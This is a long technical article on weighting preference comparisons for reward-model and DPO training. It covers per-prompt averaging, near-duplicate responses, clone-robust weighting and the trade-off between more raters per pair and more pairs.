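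The InstructGPT method puts all of a prompt's pairs in the same update and divides their total loss by the number of pairs. Grouping the pairs prevents repeated updates on the same response, which averaging alone would not do. Averaging the loss evens out the influence of different prompts. Without it, a nine-response prompt would have six times the influence of a four-response prompt, even with its pairs grouped.

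Neither the main text nor the appendix on reward model training reports a run with only one of the changes. A third difference, the number of updates, may also have contributed. At 64 prompts per batch, the 33,000 training prompts make about 520 updates. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the shuffled run's batch size, but if it was 64 comparisons, that run made 6 to 36 times as many updates, which gave the model far more opportunity to fit the training data.

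Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it only matters when prompts have different numbers of pairs. If every prompt had nine responses, dividing by its 36 pairs would shrink the whole loss by a constant factor, which Adam, the optimizer OpenAI used, largely cancels.

There seem to be no ablations from 2025 or 2026 that change only the weight of each prompt when training a reward model or running DPO. The closest recent evidence is about reusing the same responses in several pairs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 2026) asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers, then trained a reward model on pairs of those hypotheses. When the training set included pairs whose outcome followed from other pairs, training accuracy was near 90% but test accuracy was below 60%. Keeping only the four consecutive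 pairs from each set of five removed most of the overfitting, and test accuracy settled at about 61%.

Unequal prompt weights can't explain much of that overfitting, since nearly every scientist rated the same number of hypotheses. Repeated use of the same hypotheses is a more likely cause. Each hypothesis appears four times when all ten pairs are used, but at most twice when only the consecutive pairs are. However, the smaller training set also meant fewer updates per pass, and the gain in test accuracy may have been only a point or two. Bao and colleagues don't report trying OpenAI's solution, which would have let them keep all ten pairs.

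*Length Value Model* (2026) tested grouping by itself in a related task, training a model on several responses per prompt to predict how much longer a response would run. With the amount of data per update held constant, fully shuffled batches consistently gave a lower loss on held-out data than batches grouped by prompt. The task needs no pairs, so each response entered training once per pass under either arrangement. Grouping therefore had no repetition to prevent and only reduced the variety of prompts in each update. This suggests that grouping helps reward models because it prevents repeated updates on the same response, and has little value otherwise.

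A builder with an uneven dataset could settle the question with four runs, testing shuffled and grouped comparisons each with and without averaging. All four should use the same number of comparisons per update so that they make the same number of updates.

### Four weightings of the same dataset

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts. Raters ranked nine responses for each of 100 prompts and two responses for each of the other 900. The first group yields 3,600 pairwise comparisons and the second yields 900, so 10% of the prompts supply 80% of the comparisons.

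Most weighting schemes fit one formula. Let $m_x$ be the number of comparisons on prompt $x$, $\bar\ell_x$ their average loss, and $w_x$ the weight of the prompt:

$$L = \frac{\sum_x w_x\, \bar\ell_x}{\sum_x w_x}$$

Each comparison then has weight $w_x / m_x$. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurveRL* that weighting prompts amounts to training on a different mix of prompts, where each prompt's share is its original share times its weight. They studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Choosing weights therefore means choosing which mix of prompts the reward model should be good at.

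The table compares four choices. The effective sample sizes are for estimating an average, with an assumed correlation of 0.3 (again illustrative) between comparisons on the same prompt. For the last row, suppose that the product's logs contain requests for all 1,000 prompts, and that 4% of those requests are for the nine-response prompts. The symbol $f_x$ stands for the number of requests for prompt $x$.

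| Weighting | $w_x$ | Share of the loss from nine-response prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per comparison | $m_x$ | 80% | 480 |
| Equal per prompt | 1 | 10% | 1,070 |
| By effective sample size | $m_x / (1 + (m_x - 1)r)$ | 26% | 1,210 |
| By how often users ask | $f_x$ | 4% | 970 |

**Weighting every comparison equally** is the default. It makes the reward model as accurate as possible on a typical row of the dataset. If the nine-response prompts are mostly programming tasks, the model will mostly learn what raters like in code. This weighting can also waste labels: the 4,500 comparisons carry about as much information as 480 independent ones, whereas keeping one comparison per prompt would give 1,000.

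**Equal weight per prompt** is the InstructGPT method. It optimizes for accuracy on a typical prompt, and its precision hardly depends on the unknown correlation. For this dataset, its effective sample size is always between 1,000 and 1,110, while that of equal weight per comparison ranges from 155 to 4,500. Equal weight per comparison is more precise only if the correlation is below about 0.11, so equal weight per prompt is the safer default for a builder who hasn't measured the correlation. The drawback is that a prompt with 36 comparisons gets no more influence than a prompt with one, even though its average is more reliable.

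**Weighting by effective sample size** corrects this by weighting each prompt by how much information it provides. A nine-response prompt then counts as much as 3.1 two-response prompts if the correlation is 0.3, and as much as eight if it is 0.1. This is the most precise option if raters want the same things on every prompt, for example if they prefer brevity equally strongly on all of them. If their tastes differ between prompts, the result describes a mix of prompts that depends on the labelling budget and matches neither the dataset nor what users ask.

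**Weighting by how often users send each prompt** is meant to make the reward model accurate on a typical request. It is somewhat less precise than equal weight per prompt because it puts even more weight on prompts with only one comparison. The loss of precision may be worth it if the reward model will be used to train a chatbot for the same users.

Capping the number of pairs per prompt is a simpler compromise. A cap of five would leave 500 pairs from the nine-response prompts and 900 from the others, so the first group's share would be 36%. Stanford researchers recommend a cap for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments. They collected at most 50 comments per post, which can form up to 1,225 pairs. In one experiment, they trained a model on no more than five preferences per post, using only pairs in which one comment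 had at least twice the other's score. It predicted close preferences better than models trained on more data. Because they also filtered pairs by score, the experiment doesn't show how much the cap contributed.

Weights can also affect whether training stays stable. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), a reinforcement learning study, training stayed stable when prompt weights were fixed in advance. Without the weights, accuracy rose slightly faster at first but fell sharply after 1,500 steps. When the researchers computed the weights during the run, training collapsed after about 100 steps. The researchers didn't train on human comparisons, so these results are mainly a reason to keep weights fixed and watch a validation set.

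### When frequency reflects demand

Weighting prompts by frequency makes sense only if the counts come from users' requests. If a thousand people ask how to remove a wine stain and ten ask how to restore a fresco, errors on wine stains affect more people. The best source for these counts is an unfiltered log of the product in which the model will run.

The number of comparisons in a dataset is usually a poor substitute for such a log, because it depends on how the builder collected them. InstructGPT's rankings varied in length because OpenAI wanted to collect comparisons quickly, so a ranking of nine doesn't indicate that a prompt is popular. On Reddit, the number of comments shows how many people wanted to answer a question, not how many wanted to ask it. The Stanford researchers also started from each forum's highest-scoring posts and searched for up to 25 posts similar to each one, so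 a topic can be common in their data because of the search. Pooling two versions of one public dataset doubles its prompts regardless of how often users ask them.

Even real logs need some cleaning, because one customer's script may send the same request thousands of times. Counting distinct users instead of requests reduces this problem. The count should include all rewordings of a request, or a question that people phrase in many ways will look rare.

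Cleaning can also erase the record of how often people made each request, as OpenAI's deduplication and cap on prompts per user did in the InstructGPT dataset. A builder who may want frequency weights later should record the counts before deduplicating.

If every request in a dataset receives exactly one comparison, giving each comparison equal weight also weights prompts by how often users send them. Chatbot Arena data is close to this before its organisers deduplicate it. Giving each prompt equal weight instead would remove this useful information about demand, whereas in the InstructGPT data it would remove differences that come from how the comparisons were collected.

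How often a prompt appears also doesn't measure how much an error on it matters. Questions about drug doses may be rare, but a bad answer to one can do more harm than a hundred bad answers about stains. A builder can raise the weight of such prompts by hand, preferably before seeing any test results.

### Rankings split into pairs for DPO

Converting rankings into rows for DPO creates the same imbalance. A ranking of nine responses becomes 36 rows, and ordinary shuffling spreads them over the whole training pass, so DPO updates the language model on each response up to eight times.

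Pairing the best response with just one other, as the developers of the chatbot Zephyr did, avoids this and gives every prompt equal weight. But with four responses per prompt, this method discards half the responses.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) tested whether DPO benefits from the discarded responses. It used UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. The last column shows how often each model beat the one-pair model in direct comparisons.

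| Pairs per prompt | MT-bench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Wins against one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| Best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| All six | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |

The researchers call the use of all six pairs harmful, but the evidence for that is weak. The six-pair model scored highest of the three on MT-bench, which has only 80 questions. The direct comparisons used the same questions, so 48.1% is well within chance variation of 50%. A fairer conclusion is that the five extra pairs brought no clear benefit. Every prompt had four responses, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of weighting prompts unequally. It does show that the way a ranking is split into pairs changes how often each response wins. With three pairs, only the best response is ever chosen. With all six, the second-best response is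 chosen twice and rejected once, so the model also learns to imitate mediocre answers.

The same researchers tried losses that treat all four responses to a prompt together instead of in pairs, so each prompt contributes one term. Models trained with these losses won 57% and 59% of direct comparisons with the one-pair model. Going from two to four responses raised the average benchmark score from 81.9 to 83.5. Such losses are worth considering when the responses have numerical ratings.

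A synthetic example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how uneven counts can change what DPO learns. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The language model is deliberately too simple to fit these scores. It has a single parameter, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and C–A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average true score |
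|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 50 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

In the first case, the 50 comparisons between A and C mostly favor A. They push the parameter up, which makes B the least likely response even though it is the best. The trained model does worse than one that picks at random, which would average 1.0. With equal counts, B becomes the most likely response. Giving each of the three pairs the same total weight would have the same effect in this example, without any new labels.

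A more flexible model could fit all three scores, and with enough data the counts would no longer matter. Similarly, the weights on prompts matter only when the data are limited or when the model must get worse on some prompts to improve on others. A real language model has billions of parameters, so the reversal in this example may be rare in practice, but it shows why more comparisons don't always lead to a better result.

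To give prompts equal weight in DPO, a builder can add a column with the weight $1/m_x$ and multiply each row's loss by it. Grouping takes more work, because the code has to keep a prompt's rows together and compute each response's probability only once per update. If the training software supports neither, the builder can draw one random pair from each prompt before training. Averaged over the random draws, this optimises the same loss as equal weight per prompt, and no response appears in more than one update per pass. But one pass then uses only 1,000 of the 4,500 comparisons in the worked example.

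## How near-duplicate responses change the learned reward

Giving prompts equal weight doesn't balance the answers within each prompt. If a language model writes eight responses and five are versions of the same answer, most comparisons on that prompt involve that answer. If raters share tastes, this duplication mostly wastes labels. If their tastes differ, it can change which response gets the highest score, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't correct that.

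### Average win rates

Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 65%, and A and C each win half of their comparisons with each other. No three scores reproduce these figures under the Bradley-Terry model. A and C would need equal scores, so B would have to beat them equally often, but B beats A in only 40% of comparisons and C in 65%. Figures like these can arise when a dataset pools raters with different tastes. The best-fitting scores are then a compromise that depends on how often each opponent appears.

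Write $P(x \succ y)$ for the share of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$, and count a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The average win rate of response $x$ among $m$ responses is

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} P(x \succ y)$$

Ranking candidates by this average is equivalent to the Borda count voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the regularised Bradley-Terry fit puts responses in exactly this order. Regularisation adds a penalty on large scores to the loss, which keeps the scores finite even if one response wins every comparison.

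The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$W(x) = c\,r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the strength of the penalty. The last term is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for $x$. The whole right-hand side rises with $r(x)$, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

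The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for every response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the builder draws some responses more often than others, the same result holds with an average weighted by how often each one is drawn. The disagreement can also come from different instructions rather than different people. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others, and a reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction each rater was following.

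### What one extra copy does

Now add a second copy of C to the three responses.

| Response | Win rate among A, B and C | With a second copy of C | With both copies at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| B | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.517 |
| C | 0.450 | 0.463 | 0.450 |

B now scores higher than A, although no rater's preferences have changed. Before averaging, A's win rates add up to 1.60 and B's to 1.55. Each copy of C adds 0.50 to A's total and 0.65 to B's, so one copy is enough to overturn A's lead of 0.05. The true share of raters who prefer A to B is 60% throughout, but with a negligible penalty, the fitted scores predict about 52% before the copy is added and about 47% afterwards.

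Adding copies of C could move the runner-up, B, ahead of the leader, A, because B beats C more often than A does. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore submit more versions of C. A copy of an opponent that A and B beat equally often would leave their order unchanged, and a copy of A would increase A's lead.

Taking a majority vote on every pair before training doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many others they defeat. With two extra copies of C, B beats all three versions of C and loses to A, while A beats B and ties with each version of C. If a tie counts as half a win, B scores 3 and A scores 2.5.

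Halving each copy's weight restores the original win rates exactly, as the last column shows. It also keeps the raters' judgments of both copies, whereas deleting one copy would discard some of them.

### A weighted fit that tolerates copies

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this into a formal requirement. They define the distance between two responses as the distance between their embeddings. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing score by more than $\delta$, and the two near-copies get scores within $\delta$ of each other.

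The definition applies only when the data match the whole population's preferences. In a small sample, a near-copy of a response adds new votes on nearly the same answer, and those votes should affect the scores.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit fails this requirement. Their counterexample has three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
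| 30% | C, A, B |
| 30% | B, C, A |

Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model on its own, but the mixture doesn't. A initially has the highest average win rate, 0.53. Adding a copy of C puts B ahead, with about 0.54 to A's 0.51.

A builder can repair this case by merging exact copies. Near-copies are harder, because any merging rule needs a cut-off. Two responses just inside it count once and two just outside it count twice, so a tiny change in wording can still move the scores. Procaccia and colleagues instead minimise a weighted loss:

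$$-\sum_{x,\,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\log\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $x$ than to any other response in the dataset. If the responses are evenly spread, the weights are equal and the result matches that of a standard fit.

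They illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a square:

| Position | Weight with three responses | Weight after adding a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The added response takes most of its weight from the response it nearly duplicates, and the two distant responses lose little. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates, provided that each rater's scores change gradually as the embedding changes. A very close copy barely alters the other weights or the win rates, so it barely alters the loss. Because the penalty gives the loss a single, well-defined minimum, a small change in the loss can move the scores only a little. They also prove that no method can always recover the average of two kinds of raters' scores from such data, a problem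 covered in the section on conflicting judgments.

### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, then simulated three types of raters with different tastes. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of these descriptions. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. Neural networks learned the scores from the descriptions' embeddings.

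With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted fit, the topics' scores stayed about the same.

This confirms that the reversal can happen with real text and a neural network, but the study's design made it likely. The simulated raters have the same shares and circular tastes as those in the proof, with romance, art and food as A, B and C. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall so neatly into topics, and that they didn't measure how common near-copies are in practice.

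They also argue that the datasets are too large for chance alone to explain the change, but a rough calculation makes that less certain. If the simulated raters followed their tastes exactly, romance would lead art by 3.3 percentage points of average win rate in the first dataset and trail by 5 in the second. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of each gap is between 2.5 and 3 points. The study's error bars show how much scores vary among descriptions, not how much the result would vary between fresh datasets.

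### Objections to the weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that two very similar responses can get very different weights. In the square example, one gets 0.395 and the other 0.025. An exact copy of the response at (1, 1) would split the weight equally with the original, but a copy moved slightly to the left would get almost all of it.

This doesn't contradict the robustness theorem, which assumes unlimited data. In that case, if two responses have the same win rates, it doesn't matter how the weight is split between them. The split matters when data is limited, because the judgments of the response with little weight barely affect the fit. In a simple average, votes on two responses with weights of 0.395 and 0.025 are about as informative as votes on 1.1 equally weighted responses.

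Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a different rule, designed for combining tests in a benchmark. The rule draws a ball of the same radius around every item and divides each point equally among the items whose balls contain it. Averaging over many radii gives the final weights. Near-copies have almost the same ball, so they get almost the same weight.

A drawback of their rule is that a copy can change the weights of items near it, though it leaves distant ones almost untouched. They allow this because, as they prove, a rule that treats symmetric arrangements alike and never lets copies change a group's total weight must sometimes give near-identical items weights as different as 1/4 and 1/8. They didn't test the rule on preference data.

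Both rules depend on the embedding. If it places a correct and an incorrect solution close together because they share most of their words, the weighted fit treats them as near-copies. The nearest-region rule also depends on the boundaries of the response space. For the Paris study, Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube and reported similar results with other choices. Most points in such a cube probably don't correspond to text anyone would write. A garbled response far from all the sensible ones could also have a large region, which would give it more influence than any of them.

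Another approach, the maximal lottery, doesn't use scores. It gives each response a probability of being chosen, so that no other response or mixture of responses beats the lottery on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that exact copies don't affect it, but near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose A beats C 50.5% of the time instead of tying. A then beats every other response, so the lottery always picks A. If a near-copy of C that beats A 50.5% of the time is added, the lottery picks A only 59% of the time, the near-copy 39% and B 2%.

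### Choosing one response from four

In the examples so far, raters compared two responses at a time. Near-copies distort the learned reward more when raters pick a favourite from a longer list. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RLHF and IIA* with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?"

GPT-3.5 usually answered the question in a short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time whether it saw two responses or four. Xu and colleagues used 800 such choices to train reward models based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

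| Responses shown in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | About 70% |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | Below 50% |

An accuracy of 70% is about the best possible here, because the simulated raters were split 70 to 30. The reward models trained on four responses mostly gave GPT-3.5's answer the higher score, against the majority's preference.

The fault comes from an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Xu and colleagues give the example of people naming their favourite pet. If half choose "dog" and half choose "cat", adding "feline" to the list should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at 50%. Under the assumption, each option would get a third. If "dog" is chosen half the time and "cat" and "feline" a quarter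 each, a model fitted under this assumption will rate dogs as twice as popular as cats.

The three similar GPT-4 responses also split their votes. Together they got 70%, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response got 30%. The fitted scores therefore predict that the GPT-3.5 response would win 56% of direct comparisons, but it actually wins about 30%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but the obvious conversion, which pairs each favourite with the three responses it beat, gives the same 56%. In 1,000 choices, the 300 choices of GPT-3.5 yield 900 pairs in its favour. The 700 choices of GPT-4 yield only 700 pairs against GPT-3.5, because the other 1,400 are between two GPT-4 responses. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 900 of the 1,600 pairs that compare the two models. Pairing each favourite with one random loser gives the same proportion.

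Full rankings like those for InstructGPT avoid this error. A rater who wants background ranks all three GPT-4 responses above the short one, so GPT-4 wins three pairs instead of one. Over 1,000 rankings, GPT-4 would win 2,100 of 3,000 pairs, or 70%. Merging the three similar answers into one option before training would also give the correct 70%.

A language model that already writes popular answers makes the problem worse. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, the model writes the popular kind with probability $\zeta$, and each rater picks a favourite from $n$ responses. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training favours the unpopular kind if the share of raters who prefer the popular kind is below

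$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}$$

For $\zeta = 0.8$, this threshold is 50% with pairs and 66% with four responses, and it approaches 80% for long lists. So with four responses, an answer that 60% of raters prefer would lose. The result applies to both reward models and DPO when they learn from choices among three or more responses.

Some training methods fail even with pairs because they score a response by its log-probability, without DPO's reference model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea with ten possible phrasings, and 40% prefer one with a hundred. To match these preferences, the language model must make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. Because the second idea has ten times as many phrasings, the model would express the first only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, which can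 be worded in more ways.

### How common near-copies are

*Artificial Hivemind* compares responses from 25 language models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar responses to each question came from about eight different models on average, so adding responses from other models may bring in more versions of the same answer.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much of that similarity reflects copying. *Artificial Hivemind* treats an embedding similarity of 0.8 as a sign that responses have converged, but the later study found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also exceed 0.8. Merging responses at that threshold would therefore discard many distinct answers.

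The two studies also disagree about responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". The original describes two clusters of answers, while the critique found one dominant image and many rarer ones. One dominant answer could also be a problem for a reward model, because every other response's average win rate would depend largely on how often it beats that answer. Neither study measured how often this changes the top-scoring response in a human preference dataset, and there seem to be no published tests of the weighted fit on human comparisons.

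A builder can test how near-duplicates affect the learned reward without buying new labels. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses, and these groups can also be used to weight the comparisons. The builder clusters the responses to each prompt, gives each cluster a total weight of one, split equally among its responses, and multiplies each comparison's loss by the weights of its two responses. A comparison between a response from a cluster of five and one from a cluster of two then has a weight of one tenth. Comparisons within a cluster can be left out, since they mostly record small differences in style.

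The builder can then train one reward model with these weights and one without, and read the prompts where the two models rank different responses first. Ordinary test accuracy would be biased toward the unweighted model, because a test set drawn from the same data contains the same surplus of copies. The test comparisons therefore need the same kind of weights.

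## How many raters should judge each comparison

The weights described so far apply to judgments the builder already has. When buying new ones, the builder can get a second judgment of an old pair or a first judgment of a new pair. A second judgment makes the existing label more reliable, while a new pair gives the reward model another comparison to learn from. Developers often don't explain how they make this choice, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

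### What an agreement rate implies

Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each rater finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ determines $p$:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

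With $a = 0.726$, each rater is right 84% of the time. A majority of three is right if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 93%. 12,000 labels could therefore cover 12,000 pairs with one rater each, with about 2,000 pairs labeled wrong, or 4,000 pairs with three raters each, with about 290 labeled wrong.

The effective sample size formula from the first section gives the information added by each extra judgment. If a vote for the first response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, with the responses in random order, two raters' votes on the same pair have a correlation of $r = 2a - 1$, which is 0.452 here. Two votes on one pair are then equivalent to $2/1.452$, or 1.38, independent votes, and three are equivalent to 1.58. The second judgment thus adds 0.38 times as much information as a judgment of an unrelated new pair, and the third adds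 only 0.20 times as much.

| Agreement | Dataset | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Value of a second judgment, in new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | HH-RLHF | 75% | 85% | 0.59 |
| 72.6% | InstructGPT | 84% | 93% | 0.38 |
| About 80% | LegalRewardBench | 89% | 96% | 0.25 |

A second judgment is worth more when agreement is low, because the first one then says less about how the next rater will vote.

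The HH-RLHF figure comes from the dataset's creators. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters judged some of the same data and matched the original labels 59% of the time. The 80% figure for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal questions, comes from a blind recheck of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. That is only about 67 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 90%.

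### When raters hold different values

An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. At least three situations would produce 72.6%:

| Cause of the disagreement | What a majority of three does | Share of 2–2 splits among four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a right answer, and each rater misses it 16% of the time | Cuts the errors to 7% | 11% |
| Nobody is wrong, but 16% of people prefer the less popular response in every pair | Hides most of the minority's votes | 11% |
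| Everyone agrees on 45% of pairs, and opinion is evenly divided on the rest | Changes nothing on the agreed pairs and amounts to a coin toss on the others | 21% |

The 93% accuracy of a majority vote applies only if raters disagree because some of them make mistakes. If opinion is evenly divided, there is no right answer for a majority to find. For estimating an average, a second judgment of the same pair is worth 0.38 new pairs in all three cases, because its value depends only on the agreement rate.

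Three raters per pair aren't enough to tell whether disagreement comes from some pairs that divide raters evenly or from a minority of the same size on every pair. Three votes are either unanimous or split 2–1, so if two raters agree at rate $a$, the share of unanimous pairs is $(3a-1)/2$, or 59% here, in both cases. With four raters, the number of 2–2 splits can distinguish the two.

Asking the same raters to judge a comparison again can distinguish mistakes from a consistent minority preference, which even four votes can't do. A careless rater contradicts herself about as often as she contradicts other people, while a rater with unusual tastes makes the same choice again. In the study of chatbot memory from the first section, raters repeated their choice only 68% of the time, so some disagreement in preference data is probably due to inconsistent raters.

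### Why evaluation studies give different answers

Three studies of how to divide ratings between items and raters seem to contradict each other. All three are about using human ratings to compare finished systems, and none trained a model on the ratings.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used professional translators to mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. Three translators rated every output for 181 documents in each of two language pairs. The paper then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a repeated study preserved every significant difference between systems. With the total number of ratings fixed, one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

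This is what theory predicts for an average. If $N$ items have $K$ ratings each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{v_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{v_{\text{noise}}}{NK}$$

where $v_{\text{item}}$ is the variation between items and $v_{\text{noise}}$ the variation between ratings of the same item. With $NK$ fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when $K = 1$. The translators' rankings also show how disagreements cancel out. For English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

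Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer ratings on more items. One of their measures was the distance between a model's average answer and the raters' average answer on each item. That distance is hard to measure with few ratings, because noise makes even a perfect model look wrong.

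For example, suppose that ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1. Model A's answers have the same distribution as the raters', while model B's are shifted up by 0.5 on every item. With one rating and one answer from each model per item, the average errors are 1.13 for A and 1.20 for B. With 100 ratings and 100 answers from each model per item, they are 0.11 and 0.50. On a budget of 2,500 ratings, the gap between the models is about three standard errors with one rating per item and about twelve with 100, even though the latter covers only 25 items.

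When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Their figure of 100 is also an extrapolation, because they simulated ratings from distributions fitted to real data, including two datasets of offensive or toxic posts with only five ratings per item.

Their simulation treated every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. This raised the best number of ratings per item for measuring average error from 40 to 100 on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on toxicity ratings of comments. When the simulated difference between the models was smaller, the best number rose only from 80 to 100 for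 safety and from 8 to 10 for toxicity.

More raters are needed because a strict rater is strict on every item, so adding items doesn't average out her habits. With $R$ different people in the study, their habits add about $v_{\text{rater}}/R$ to the variance, which shrinks only as more people take part. In the safety data, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so adding another person meant collecting another rating of every conversation.

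A preference dataset doesn't have this restriction. A builder can spread 12,000 single judgments over 200 raters and reduce the influence of individual habits without having any pair judged twice. The toxicity results support this. About 17,000 people had rated roughly 31 comments each, and one rating per item was still best for measuring accuracy.

The usual measure for testing reward models is also an average, the share of comparisons on which the model agrees with the label. Suppose two reward models pick the right response 80% and 75% of the time. At InstructGPT's agreement rate, and if all disagreement comes from mistakes, single labels shrink the expected gap from 5 points to 3.4, and majority labels from three raters shrink it to 4.3. But for the same number of labels, majority labels cover a third as many pairs, so the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. Single labels are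 therefore better for finding out which model is more accurate, though they understate the accuracy of both. Testing how well a model predicts the share of people who prefer a response requires many raters per pair.

### Relabelling training data

The question of how many raters should label each training example goes back to Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis's *Get Another Label?* (2008). They trained decision trees on twelve small datasets and simulated raters by flipping some of the labels. On a mushroom dataset, relabeling the same 100 examples helped more than adding new ones when raters were right 60% of the time. New examples helped more when raters were right 80% of the time and training began with 50 examples.

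Those accuracies correspond to agreement rates of 52% and 68%, so InstructGPT's raters were more reliable than either simulated group. The price of a new example also mattered. When an unlabelled example cost as much as three labels and raters were right 60% of the time, collecting five labels per example beat single labelling on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the twelfth.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives a bound on a classifier's error that, when new examples are free, favours labelling each example once if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. Two such raters would agree about 71% of the time. Agreement is just above that level in InstructGPT and below it in HH-RLHF. The threshold isn't a sharp boundary, however, because single labels were still best in the paper's image classification experiments when raters were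 much less accurate.

That result depended on the training method, which estimates each rater's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions and gives unreliable raters less weight. In one experiment where four fifths of the simulated raters answered at random, five labels per image worked better than one when training used an older method that judges raters only by their agreement with each other. Anyone who plans to collect only one label per comparison should therefore record who gave each label and have every rater judge many pairs.

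In *ActiveLab* (2023), by contrast, an algorithm chose between relabelling old examples and labelling new ones, and the resulting classifier was at least as accurate as one trained only on new examples. Relabelling seemed vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. But the experiment had only 1,500 unlabelled examples, and the algorithm picked which labels to recheck. Relabelling is more attractive when new examples are scarce or would add little to what the model has already learned.

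*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a similar effect of budget size when fine-tuning language models on yes-or-no questions. Good labels cost $1 and weak ones $0.10. Buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, and buying only good ones was best above $1,024. A majority vote of three raters also gives a better label than a single rater, but it costs three times as much, while the good labels in this study cost ten times as much as the weak ones.

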